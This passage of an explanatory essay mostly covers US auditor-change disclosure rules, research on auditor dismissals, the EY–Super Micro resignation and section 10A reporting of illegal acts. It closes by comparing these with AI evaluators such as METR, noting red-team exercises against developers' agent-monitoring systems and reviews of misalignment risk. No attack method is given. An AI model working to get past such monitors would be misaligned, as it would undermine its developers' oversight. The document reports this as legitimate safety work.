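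The new firm can hear about the $9 million dispute, conclude that the former auditor was too strict, and still take the client. But it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the dispute if the accounts turn out to be wrong, and that should make a careful firm more cautious. A firm that declines the work because of what it heard must keep the information confidential. The company can then approach another firm, which has to make the same inquiries from the beginning.

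If several firms are bidding, the former auditor does not have to answer any of them until the company has chosen one. This spares it from repeating the same account to every bidder, but the firms then prepare their bids and try to win over management before hearing the former auditor's side.

### Earlier consultations and later transactions

Two further disclosures are aimed directly at opinion shopping. Under the first, the company must disclose whether it consulted its new auditor, during the same two financial years and the months since, about how to account for a specific transaction or what kind of opinion the firm might give. This applies if the firm gave a written report, or oral advice that the firm considers an important factor in the company's decision. If the consultation concerned a disagreement or reportable event with the former auditor, the company must disclose it however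 minor the advice was.

The company then has to identify the issue, summarize what the new firm said, and attach any written advice. It must also state whether it consulted the former auditor on the same issue and, if so, summarize that firm's view, which lets investors compare the two firms' views. The new firm gets to review the text before the company files it, and may write to the SEC to correct or clarify the account.

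The second disclosure, in Item 304(b), comes later and derives from the footnote Burton proposed in 1974. It applies if a disagreement or reportable event accompanied the change of auditor, similar material transactions occur in the year of the change or the year after, and the company accounts for them in a way the former auditor apparently would have rejected. The company must then describe the disagreement or event, even if it has already disclosed it, and show how the former auditor's method would have affected the accounts.

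Say the software company signs an $8 million contract on similar terms in December 2026, and its new auditor lets it record the full amount at once. If the former auditor would have allowed only $2 million that year, the company must disclose that its revenue would have been $6 million lower under that auditor's method. But the company decides whether a later contract is similar and what the former auditor would have allowed, and the duty to disclose ends after the second year.

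### The software company's filing

On June 3 the audit committee dismisses the auditor and chooses the firm that had backed management's treatment of the contract in January. The firm questions the former auditor, considers the answers and formally accepts the work on Monday, June 8. The company can report both events in one filing on June 9. In plain words, the filing would read something like this:

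> On June 3, 2026, our audit committee dismissed our auditor. The auditor's reports on our 2024 and 2025 accounts contained no adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification, and raised no doubt about our survival. In January and February 2026 we disagreed with the auditor about a $12 million contract. We had recorded the whole amount as revenue for 2025, and the auditor concluded that we had to defer $9 million. We changed the accounts, which satisfied the auditor. The audit committee discussed the matter with the auditor, and we have authorized the auditor to answer its successor's questions fully. On June 8, 2026, the committee engaged a new auditor. In January we had asked this firm about the same contract, and it told us it saw nothing wrong with recording the full amount in 2025. We had also consulted our former auditor, which disagreed, as described above.

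Management would probably prefer to describe the disagreement more vaguely. Item 304 requires the company to describe each disagreement but does not specify how much detail to give. The company might write only that it and the auditor disagreed about the timing of revenue from one contract and settled the matter. An investor reading that might not realize the disagreement affected 18% of the year's profit.

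The former auditor could supply the missing details in its letter. It could give the $9 million figure, explain that management changed the accounts only after the audit firm's technical department had backed the audit team, and add that it suspected the other firm had seen only part of the contract. If the company had reported no disagreements, the auditor could contradict it. But the auditor could also write that it agreed with the company's vague version, and most readers would then look no further.

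If the company files on June 9 without the letter, it must file the letter by Wednesday, June 24, since June 19 is a federal holiday. But if the letter arrives on Monday, June 15, the company must file it by June 17. The auditor's own notice to the SEC is due by June 10. The company's proxy statements must also repeat its account of the auditor change, and the former auditor can add a short statement there. Cooley advises repeating the account for at least two years.

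### What investors still don't learn

None of this would have become public if the company had kept its auditor, so when an auditor gives in to a threat of dismissal and stays, the public still doesn't find out.

A company can also avoid disclosure by waiting. The dispute took place in early 2026, so it falls within the two latest financial years until the end of 2028. If the company dismisses the auditor in January 2029, it no longer has to mention the dispute. This means keeping an unwanted auditor for nearly three years, during which the auditor may raise new objections, but a company that only wants to avoid embarrassment may think it worthwhile.

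Investors hear from the company first and might have only its version between June 9 and June 24. The share price will probably have reacted by the time the auditor's letter appears. In the letter, the auditor is replying to what the company chose to write, so the company decides which subjects come up and in what order.

The rule covers only consultations with the new auditor, so the company could have avoided disclosing the January consultation by hiring a third firm in June. It could use one firm's opinion to pressure its auditor and then give the audit to a different firm.

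The company need not explain why it changed auditors. It must disclose the dispute and the dismissal, but not whether one led to the other. It may volunteer a reason, such as a lower fee, but the former auditor could then dispute that in its letter, so a cautious company has good reason to say nothing. The new auditor should ask the former one why it thinks the company made the change, but both firms must keep the answer confidential.

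## What auditor-change disclosures have revealed in practice

Companies don't have to say why they changed auditors, and most don't. The consulting firm Glass Lewis counted 1,430 US public companies that changed auditors in 2005. In 72% of cases the company gave no reason, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *Parsing the Reasons for Auditor Resignations* (2006). Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007) reported that Glass Lewis counted 1,322 companies that changed auditors in 2006, with no reason given in more than 1,000 cases. Changing auditors is common, with 8% to 13% of companies doing so each year from 2005 to 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points*.

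The audit firm Grant Thornton urged the SEC to require companies to give a reason for every auditor change. In 2008 a Treasury advisory committee asked the SEC to make companies report and characterize every change, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing advisory committee approves recommendations*. The committee also wanted audit firms to notify the PCAOB when the partner in charge of an audit left early.

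When a company changes auditors, it must disclose disagreements and reportable events, but it need not give a reason for the change. Disclosures of disagreements and reportable events are therefore a better test of whether the rule works than the reasons companies give.

### How often companies disclose a dispute

McConnell (1984), cited by Rietberg, found that 14% of auditor changes followed disagreements between the company and its auditor. The figures in three later studies aren't comparable to McConnell's. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) counted reportable events. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?* (Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues, 2005) looked only at resignations. *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor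 Auditors* (Lei, Zhou and Wang, 2020) defined disagreement broadly, including other accounting issues.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell, cited by Rietberg | Auditor changes before 1985 | Disagreements, resolved or not | 14% |
| Whisenant and colleagues | 1,264 changes, 1993–1996 | Reportable events | 9% |
| Beneish and colleagues | 109 resignations, 1994–1998 | Disagreements over accounting | About 25% |
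| Lei and colleagues | 9,568 changes, 2003–2016 | Disagreements and accounting issues | 18% |

McConnell's study predates the separate category for reportable events, so some of the 14% may be warnings about weak controls, which companies had to report as disagreements at the time. The figure for resignations is high, probably because auditors usually have a reason for giving up a fee.

The 18% figure should be read with the most caution because it includes accounting issues as well as disagreements. Lei and colleagues flagged an auditor change if any of three fields in Audit Analytics, a commercial database, indicated either one. About 80% of the flagged companies had disclosed a reportable event, and 72% had a material weakness in their controls. Excluding the reportable events leaves about 355 cases, less than 4% of all changes. The true share of disagreements could be higher, because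 a company can disclose a disagreement and a reportable event together, or lower, because an accounting issue need not involve a dispute.

Much of what companies disclose seems to concern weak controls. Compliance Week reported that in one year, 152 of the 1,647 companies that had changed auditors by December 6 disclosed problems with their controls. Companies explicitly disclose a disagreement with their auditor about the accounts much less often, perhaps in a few of every hundred changes.

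### What companies leave out

Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh, in *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?*, read a small sample of Form 8-K filings and found boilerplate language and a check-the-box approach. Several of the companies had weak controls or doubtful prospects of survival before changing auditors, but many were not fully forthright about these problems. They concluded that neither companies nor auditors seemed to take the requirements seriously. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample, and judging whether a filing is forthright is partly subjective.

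Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied some 1,400 auditor dismissals and found that the problems companies disclosed in their filings didn't help to predict restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The date of the dismissal was more useful (Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). Companies usually hire their auditor early in the financial year, so a company that fires its auditor in the second half has changed its mind within months. Firing an auditor in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after year-end, raised the chance of a later restatement by roughly 40%. A risk of 10%, for example, would become about 14%.

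Burks and Stevens suspected that many companies that fired their auditors late were in a dispute with them. Yet these companies were no more likely to disclose a dispute than companies that fired their auditors early. The researchers considered that a new auditor might struggle to take over halfway through the year, but they thought undisclosed conflict was the better explanation, according to the abstract reproduced in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*.

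A separate study, *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork*, had similar results. It compared companies that switched auditors in the middle of the annual audit with companies that switched earlier. Those that switched mid-audit were riskier. They were more likely to announce a restatement, their new auditors were more likely to doubt their survival, and their share prices did worse after the change. But the study did not find that they disclosed more adverse events on Form 8-K.

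Managers were also less likely to volunteer a reason for changing auditors if there had been warning signs before the change, according to *Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market reaction*. A company with an innocent explanation has a strong incentive to offer it, so investors can learn a little from silence, but not much when about three-quarters of companies give no reason.

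Companies can explain why they changed auditors when the SEC asks. In 2010 the SEC's staff wrote to Blue Wave Group to ask why it had fired its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about the firm's expertise and that its main contact there was still a student. It had kept the firm longer than it wanted because its annual report was due. Burks suggested that the SEC regularly ask this question when it reviews companies' filings, since it already publishes the letters and replies.

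### What disclosure costs a company

Investors react to reportable events. Whisenant and colleagues found that shares in the 118 companies with reportable events lost an average of 2.75% over the three days around the filing and 5.53% over seven days, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Investors reacted more strongly when the auditor had questioned the reliability of the accounts or of management's statements than when it had only criticized the controls.

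The evidence on disagreements is less consistent. An early study by Fried and colleagues compared companies that changed auditors with similar companies that did not. Share prices seemed to fall around the time of a change, but the results did not support the SEC's requirement to describe disagreements. Lei and colleagues cite four other studies that found share prices fell significantly around the announcement of a change or a disagreement.

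*How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (2019) found that share prices began to fall 60 days before companies announced a resignation and kept falling for at least 30 days afterward. The news may leak early, or auditors may resign from companies whose business is already getting worse. So we can't attribute the whole decline to the disclosure, and a study that looks at only a few days around the filing may miss much of the decline.

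The company may also pay more for its next audit. Lei and colleagues estimate that new auditors charged companies with a flagged dispute about 25% more than similar companies without one, and they attribute the difference to risk. But the estimate does not adjust for weak controls, which were common among the flagged companies and rare among the others, so some of the increase may pay for extra work.

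These costs should discourage a company from firing an auditor it has disagreed with, but they also give the company a reason to leave the disagreement out of its filing.

### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a California company that makes servers, hired Ernst & Young (EY) as its auditor in March 2023. EY resigned 19 months later without issuing an audit report, according to Moomoo's *Super Micro Computer 8-K current report*.

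In late July 2024, while auditing the fiscal year that had ended on June 30, EY told Supermicro's audit committee that it was concerned about the company's governance, its internal controls, and whether it was giving EY complete information. EY also warned that the annual report might be late. TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant* reproduces this part of the company's filing. The board set up a special committee to investigate. Because of what EY learned during the investigation, it questioned whether the company was committed to integrity and ethical values, and whether the board could oversee the chief executive independently.

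EY sent its resignation letter to Super Micro's audit committee on Thursday, October 24. The company filed its Form 8-K on Wednesday, October 30, the last of the four business days allowed. The filing quoted EY's letter, which said that EY could no longer rely on "management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and was unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* called the language remarkably strong.

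The wording closely follows the second reportable event in Item 304, but the SEC's list covers only an auditor's loss of trust in management. EY had also lost trust in the audit committee. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an auditor that cannot trust management is supposed to turn to that committee. EY did so in July, and by October it no longer believed what the committee told it.

ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reported the fall in the company's shares. The loss was several times the average in the earlier research, but investors had concerns besides the letter. The company had no auditor to complete its annual report, which was already late. Capital Brief's *Super Micro Computer's auditor EY walks citing integrity concerns* reported that it had also paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle an SEC investigation of its accounting, without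 admitting or denying the allegations.

Super Micro disagreed with EY's decision to resign. It said it did not expect to restate its accounts and that the special committee had not finished its work (Bloomberg Tax, *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review*, 2024). EY agreed with only certain parts of the company's filing, according to Longport.

In November 2024 Super Micro hired BDO as its new auditor. In December it announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board and that the facts the committee had examined did not support EY's conclusions. The committee still recommended a new chief financial officer. Super Micro filed the overdue annual report in February 2025. BDO gave an unqualified opinion on the accounts but an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls, and in August 2025 the company again reported material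 weaknesses.

The October filing showed that EY had resigned and no longer trusted the people it dealt with. Many investors evidently took it as a sign that the accounts might be wrong, but BDO later found them fairly presented. Later evidence gave much stronger support to EY's concern about the controls. The special committee contradicted EY on integrity, but the company's own board had appointed that committee, and outsiders have seen little of the evidence on either side.

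The case also shows that a warning can stay private for months. EY told the audit committee about its concerns in July, and investors read about them three months later only because EY had resigned.

### When the auditor has to give its own reasons

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor that leaves a listed company to give the company a statement of its reasons. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to excuse it from doing so, for example because the auditor is using the statement to publicize something defamatory. The auditor must also send the statement to the public register of companies and notify the regulator.

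In principle this corrects a weakness of the American rule, under which the company writes the account and the auditor comments on it, but the auditor can still decide how much detail to give. On April 28, 2026, Crowe UK resigned as auditor of Quantum Data Energy, a company listed in London, two business days before the company's annual report was due. The company's reply on June 18, *Company’s Response to Former Auditor Resignation*, called Crowe's reasons "vague and expressed in hedged terms" and rejected them.

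Quantum Data Energy said that Crowe had never warned the company's audit committee of any matter that would prevent the audit from being finished. It said that five days before Crowe resigned, Crowe's audit partner was still planning a completion meeting for the following week. The company had asked Crowe for details but had not received them. It was considering legal action, and its shares remained suspended while a new auditor worked on the accounts.

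All of this is the company's account, and Crowe may see the events differently. In the announcement, the company disputes Crowe's reasons without repeating them, so a shareholder who reads nothing else cannot judge whether the reasons were vague. The talk of legal action suggests why an auditor might word its reasons cautiously. An auditor that makes a specific accusation may have to prove it in court, while one that hedges mostly risks a complaint that it was unclear.

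The company also said that the new auditor and the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, had both considered Crowe's reasons for leaving and the company's responses before clearing the appointment. But a regulator can clear a new auditor without deciding that the old one was wrong to leave. An American company needs no such clearance from the SEC.

EY was apparently the more outspoken of the two auditors, though no American rule required it to explain its resignation. A duty to give reasons guarantees that investors get a document from the auditor, but how much they learn from it depends on what the auditor is willing to write.

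### Deterrence or avoidance

Companies may disclose few disagreements because the rule works. A finance chief who knows a dispute will become public may decide not to fire the auditor, or may give way before the dispute becomes serious. But companies may also be firing auditors after arguments that neither side calls a disagreement. Management wants to protect the share price, and the auditor does not want to put off other clients.

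Research on the timing of auditor dismissals suggests that companies avoid disclosing disagreements. Dismissals late in the year are more often followed by restatements than earlier ones, yet the filings don't mention more disputes. If the rule deterred most bad dismissals, the remaining ones should be fairly harmless at any time of year. The SEC also saw avoidance directly in the 1970s, when former auditors' letters described disagreements that the companies had denied.

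Burks and Stevens inferred disputes that nobody observed, and financial trouble might explain why a company both changes auditors at an odd time and makes more mistakes in its accounts. The PCAOB's figures are also hard to interpret. About 29% of companies with serious restatements changed auditors, compared with an average of 11% of companies generally, but a company may replace its auditor for missing an error or for finding one.

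More importantly, these studies look only at companies that changed auditors. They leave out companies that wanted to fire their auditor but decided against it, so they can show that companies avoid disclosure but not that the rule fails to deter dismissals. Avoidance and deterrence probably both occur. The rule may well prevent the most blatant dismissals, such as firing an auditor the week after it refuses to sign, while doing little about disputes that the two sides can describe as something milder.

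Enforcement could make avoiding disclosure riskier, since filing a false or incomplete Form 8-K violates the securities laws and the SEC can bring a case. But in Broadview and Wade, the two opinion-shopping cases of the 1980s, the SEC acted over the accounting itself. A case about an omitted disagreement would be harder to win because the SEC would have to prove what the auditor would have written in its report if the matter had not been resolved. The SEC's best witness would be the former auditor, which may already have signed a letter agreeing with the company's version.

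Audit files could help show how common avoidance is. Auditors must record the disagreements they report to audit committees, and PCAOB inspectors can read those records. The inspectors could identify the disputes serious enough for Item 304, find the companies that later changed auditors, and check whether the Form 8-K mentioned the dispute. Burks and Stevens have suggested that the PCAOB start asking about dismissals in its inspections. The resulting count would be a minimum because it would exclude any dispute the auditor had labeled preliminary.

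Measuring deterrence requires a comparison with companies that can fire their auditors without filing a Form 8-K, such as audited private companies. If private companies fired their auditors after serious disputes much more often than public companies of similar size and financial health, the filing requirement would probably be part of the reason. Researchers would need audit firms' cooperation to make this comparison, because disputes at private companies are even less visible than those at public ones.

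## When auditors must report illegal acts to the board and the SEC

Companies have to disclose a dispute with their auditor only when the auditor leaves. Until then, an auditor normally reports its concerns only to the directors. The exception is section 10A(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. If an auditor finds that a company has probably broken the law and the directors do not deal with it, the SEC may have to be told within two business days.

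The law codified some existing auditing standards and expanded auditors' duties to report, as the SEC (1996) noted when it proposed a rule to implement the section.

### From the first suspicion to the SEC

The process begins when an auditor learns of something suggesting that the company has or may have committed an illegal act, even one that seems too small to affect the accounts. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the steps are:

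1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the possible effect on the accounts, including fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor considers how the company has responded. It must report directly to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that management has not taken timely and appropriate action and the board has not made it do so, and that this failure can be expected to justify a nonstandard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
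4. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it must either resign or send the SEC its report to the board within one more business day.
6. If the auditor resigns and the company has not notified the SEC, the auditor must still send the report, by the same deadline.

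An auditor who resigns under step 5 must still report to the SEC under step 6, unless the company notified the SEC and only failed to send the copy.

Suppose the software company had falsified the date of its $12 million contract instead of just reading the terms generously. In January 2026, the auditor finds emails showing that the customer signed on January 5 and that a sales executive changed the date to December 30. None of the $12 million belongs in the 2025 accounts, and falsifying the date to inflate them is very probably illegal. The auditor tells the finance chief and the audit committee. If the company removes the revenue and deals with the people responsible, the matter can end there.

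If the board backs the executive instead, the auditor might deliver its report to the full board on Tuesday, February 17. The company would have until the end of Wednesday to notify the SEC. If it had not done so by then, and the auditor had no copy of a notice, the auditor would have to send its own report to the SEC by Thursday, February 19, whether or not it resigned.

These deadlines are short, but they start only when the board receives the auditor's report. The earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so an auditor can spend weeks deciding whether an act was illegal or whether management responded adequately. An auditor that leaves during those weeks may have no conclusion to report. The company's Form 8-K should then disclose the unfinished inquiry as a reportable event, but the company writes that filing itself.

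### A private report to the regulator

Under SEC Rule 10A-1, these reports go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. The company's notice can simply name the company and the auditor, give the date of the auditor's report and summarize it. The rule, as published on FindLaw, treats the reports as investigative records, which the SEC does not have to release under the Freedom of Information Act. The company must still make its usual disclosures if the auditor leaves.

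Investors therefore don't see the report, so the share price doesn't fall when the company sends it, but the company may face an SEC investigation. To justify the paperwork, the SEC argued in its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”* that the reports still improve public disclosure, because companies and auditors are unlikely to contradict in public what they have told the SEC privately. It also thought that the duty to report gave auditors "additional leverage" to get management to correct illegal acts and adjust the accounts. John Burton had made much the same argument for his disclosure proposals in 1974.

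### Protection and penalties

Section 10A protects an audit firm from liability in private lawsuits for any finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under step 5 or 6. That protection does not cover the letter a departing auditor writes for a Form 8-K.

The protection covers what the auditor tells the SEC, but its wording does not cover what the auditor tells the board in step 3. An auditor whose client promptly notifies the SEC may therefore have less protection than one whose client does not notify it. The SEC can still take action against the auditor, and shareholders can still sue over a poor audit. The law also does not stop the company from replacing the auditor.

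The SEC can impose civil penalties on an audit firm that willfully fails to make a required report to the agency, and on anyone else who caused the failure. These penalties do not apply to an auditor that never reports to the board, but the SEC can still use its other powers, including suspending accountants from working on public companies' filings.

The SEC filed its first cases over auditors' failure to make required reports of illegal acts on October 31, 2000. It had brought seven by May 15, 2003, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Six had ended in settlements. Auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years in five of these and paid monetary penalties in the other. Some of the cases also involved other allegations, such as falsely stating that accounts followed GAAP, so the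 penalties were not always solely for failing to report.

### Why an accounting disagreement is not enough

Section 10A defines an illegal act as one that violates a law, or a rule or regulation with the force of law. In the original version of the software company's dispute, management and the auditor read the same genuine contract and disagreed about when to record the revenue. A finance chief does not break the law by arguing for the wrong treatment in a draft. Management also corrected the accounts before publishing them, so even if the first draft had been illegal, nothing would have been left to remedy. Section 10A therefore gives the auditor no duty to tell the SEC about an ordinary dispute like this.

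In practice, the line between an accounting disagreement and an illegal act is less clear. Improper revenue recognition and inadequate disclosure were among the suspected illegal acts in the reports that GAO reviewed. Accounting that starts as a questionable judgment can break the law if management knowingly publishes false figures, perhaps in a quarterly report issued before the auditor objected. The auditor has to decide when a dispute has reached that point. Auditors routinely challenge optimistic estimates, but they have good reason to hesitate before telling the board that the finance chief has probably broken the law, because doing so may end their relationship with the company.

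### Five reports a year

The SEC had received only six reports by December 14, 1999, nearly four years after the law took effect, according to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000). GAO counted 23 more in its 2003 review, for a total of 29. SEC officials said they investigated all of them. Eight of the companies had faced SEC action and ten were still under investigation. The SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, for example because the company had gone out of business, had very few assets or had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

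The pace hardly changed afterward. In its supporting statement, the SEC put the average at about five reports a year over 29 years, which implies roughly 145 in total. It had given the same rounded average in an earlier version, covering what it counted as 15 years. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information from ten or more respondents a year. In its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), the SEC explained that it had let its approval for Rule 10A-1 lapse in 2021 because it received fewer than ten reports a year, and that it was asking for approval again only in case the number rose.

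By comparison, the SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in the fiscal year before the 2003 review. About 23% of them, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing. The SEC must have learned of most of those 140 in some other way.

### Does the threat work?

AICPA representatives told GAO that there were few reports most likely because management or the board took timely action, often with help from lawyers, once the auditor raised the problem. This is plausible because an auditor can tell directors that the law gives it no choice, which is easier than saying it has decided to report them. Directors who have been warned also know that the SEC will later ask what they did about it. They will usually prefer to correct the accounts, which avoids a report.

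But the number of reports would also be low if auditors rarely discovered illegal acts or avoided the conclusions that lead to a report. They have plenty of room to avoid those conclusions, because they can end the process by deciding that an act was an honest mistake, that its effect was immaterial or that a modest response from management was appropriate. The SEC attributes the small number of reports to the section's "high reporting threshold".

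The seven enforcement cases suggest that some auditors stayed silent when they should have reported. That was one alleged failure for every four reports, although the SEC may have missed others. It looked for them in companies' Forms 8-K and in the letters audit firms sent when they stopped working for a client. GAO's earlier review is more favorable to auditors. The SEC had identified seven further cases where a report might have been necessary, and had concluded that four involved no apparent illegal act that required one. The other three had become enforcement cases.

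The condition that management has failed to act is hard to criticize, because it gives the company a reason to correct the problem. The requirement that the illegal act be material to the company's accounts limits reports to the SEC more, because a company can seriously harm others with little effect on its own accounts.

Auditors warn management and audit committees about possible illegal acts long before they have to report to the board. PCAOB inspectors could count these warnings in the audit files, which would help settle how well the threat works. If auditors give hundreds of serious warnings a year and only five lead to reports, either companies are responding well or auditors are accepting weak responses, and inspectors could read the files to see which. If auditors give only a few dozen warnings, the main problem is that they find so little.

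### The attempt to make auditors look harder

How many illegal acts auditors find depends partly on AS 2405, the PCAOB's standard on illegal acts by clients. Auditors must look for violations with a direct and material effect on the accounts, such as breaches of tax or pension law, as carefully as they look for errors and fraud. But an audit normally includes no procedures designed to detect violations with only an indirect effect (PCAOB, 2023), and the standard presumes that auditors lack a sufficient basis for recognizing possible violations of this kind (Sidley, 2023). If a chemical company illegally dumps waste, for example, the dumping may not affect the accounts until a regulator imposes a fine. An auditor that comes across the dumping must follow the steps in section 10A, but it does not have to search for it.

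In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to drop the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Auditors would have had to identify the laws and regulations whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts, assess the risk that the company had broken them, and look for signs that it had. They would also have had to ask management, the audit committee and internal auditors about violations. The PCAOB argued that breaches of environmental or money-laundering rules can lead to substantial fines, and that investors suffer more the longer violations go undetected.

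The proposal would not have changed the conditions for reporting to the SEC, which only Congress can change. It might have produced more reports by making auditors aware of more violations.

Two of the PCAOB's five board members voted against it, according to KPMG's *PCAOB proposal would expand auditors’ responsibilities* (2023). One of them, Duane DesParte, thought that identifying all these laws went far beyond both the purpose of an audit and what auditors are good at, and would force them to hire many more lawyers and other specialists, as EY (2023) reported. The Center for Audit Quality (2023) (CAQ) argued that the costs would outweigh the benefits and that auditors might end up with wider duties than management's own. It also organized a letter-writing campaign with the US Chamber of Commerce, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year*. ("NOCLAR" stands for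 noncompliance with laws and regulations.)

The objection about competence is serious, even though audit firms also had an obvious interest in avoiding extra liability. An accountant can test whether a company calculated its tax correctly, but it may take an engineer and a lawyer to establish whether a factory's emissions broke the law, and a regulator may still disagree with both. This is a reason not to make auditors search for every kind of violation, but a much weaker reason not to make them report violations they have already found.

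The PCAOB held a roundtable on the proposal in March 2024 and later issued staff guidance on auditors' existing duties. On November 18, 2024, a spokesperson said the board would take no further action on the proposal that year (Ho (2024), in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, complained that audit firms had again prevailed over investors, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*. In May 2026 the PCAOB's new leaders removed from its agenda nearly all the projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

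Within weeks, in June 2026, the PCAOB asked the public whether it should reconsider the project, according to Ho's *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026). This time the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) was in favor. Its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended giving priority to work on legal violations and fraud. The CAQ may have changed its position simply because it expects a milder standard from the new board.

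By late November the project was back on the agenda. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes a "scalable, risk-based approach" and possible alignment with section 10A, but the staff were still evaluating comments and drafting a plan. The same agenda includes research on what auditors tell audit committees, which could lead to changes in AS 1301. Auditors still work under AS 2405 and its distinction between direct and indirect effects.

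## Whom AI evaluators answer to now

An auditor that disagrees with management must tell the audit committee, and in rare cases the SEC also learns of the problem. AI evaluators have no comparable duties. Their agreements with the developers they assess almost entirely determine what they may examine, whom they tell and what they can publish.

Most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator needs the developer's consent to see unreleased models or internal records. Developers usually give it through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for AI evaluators, which would gain from better terms, but the terms disclosed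 since it was published mostly fit this description.

### Who grants access and who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 the organization tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also reports that one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and that another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Either company could have refused these exercises, both of which found new vulnerabilities.

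Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving outside evaluators access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving them ongoing access like an employee's. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions resemble the rules for auditors, but Anthropic chose them itself and can change them.

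METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for use of their models. Other evaluators accept payment. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay outside assessors and that the amount never depends on what they find.

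Unlike an auditor, METR therefore doesn't need next year's fee from the company it examines, but it does need next year's access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody censors them. The paper studied African evaluation projects and joint tests by government institutes, not METR, but the same reasoning applies. It may apply more strongly to a small evaluator than to METR, since many journalists would question a developer that shut METR out.

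The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard proposes minimum conditions for this kind of work. Adan and colleagues summarize it as saying that an evaluator should at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally should see the model's internal workings. The evaluator should also have enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator can cite it when negotiating, but a developer that dislikes the conditions can decline the evaluation.

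### Who can hold back the findings

The developer normally sees the findings before the public does. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could use publicly, according to METR posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions.

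Two reviews of the same document can have different terms. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models, and METR reviewed two sections of it. For the section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions.

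METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the section on AI-accelerated research, published on November 5. METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic also has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the October arrangement.

The right to disclose redactions is important because without it, readers of a published review can't tell whether the evaluator found little or the developer removed much of what it found.

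### METR's assessment of Anthropic

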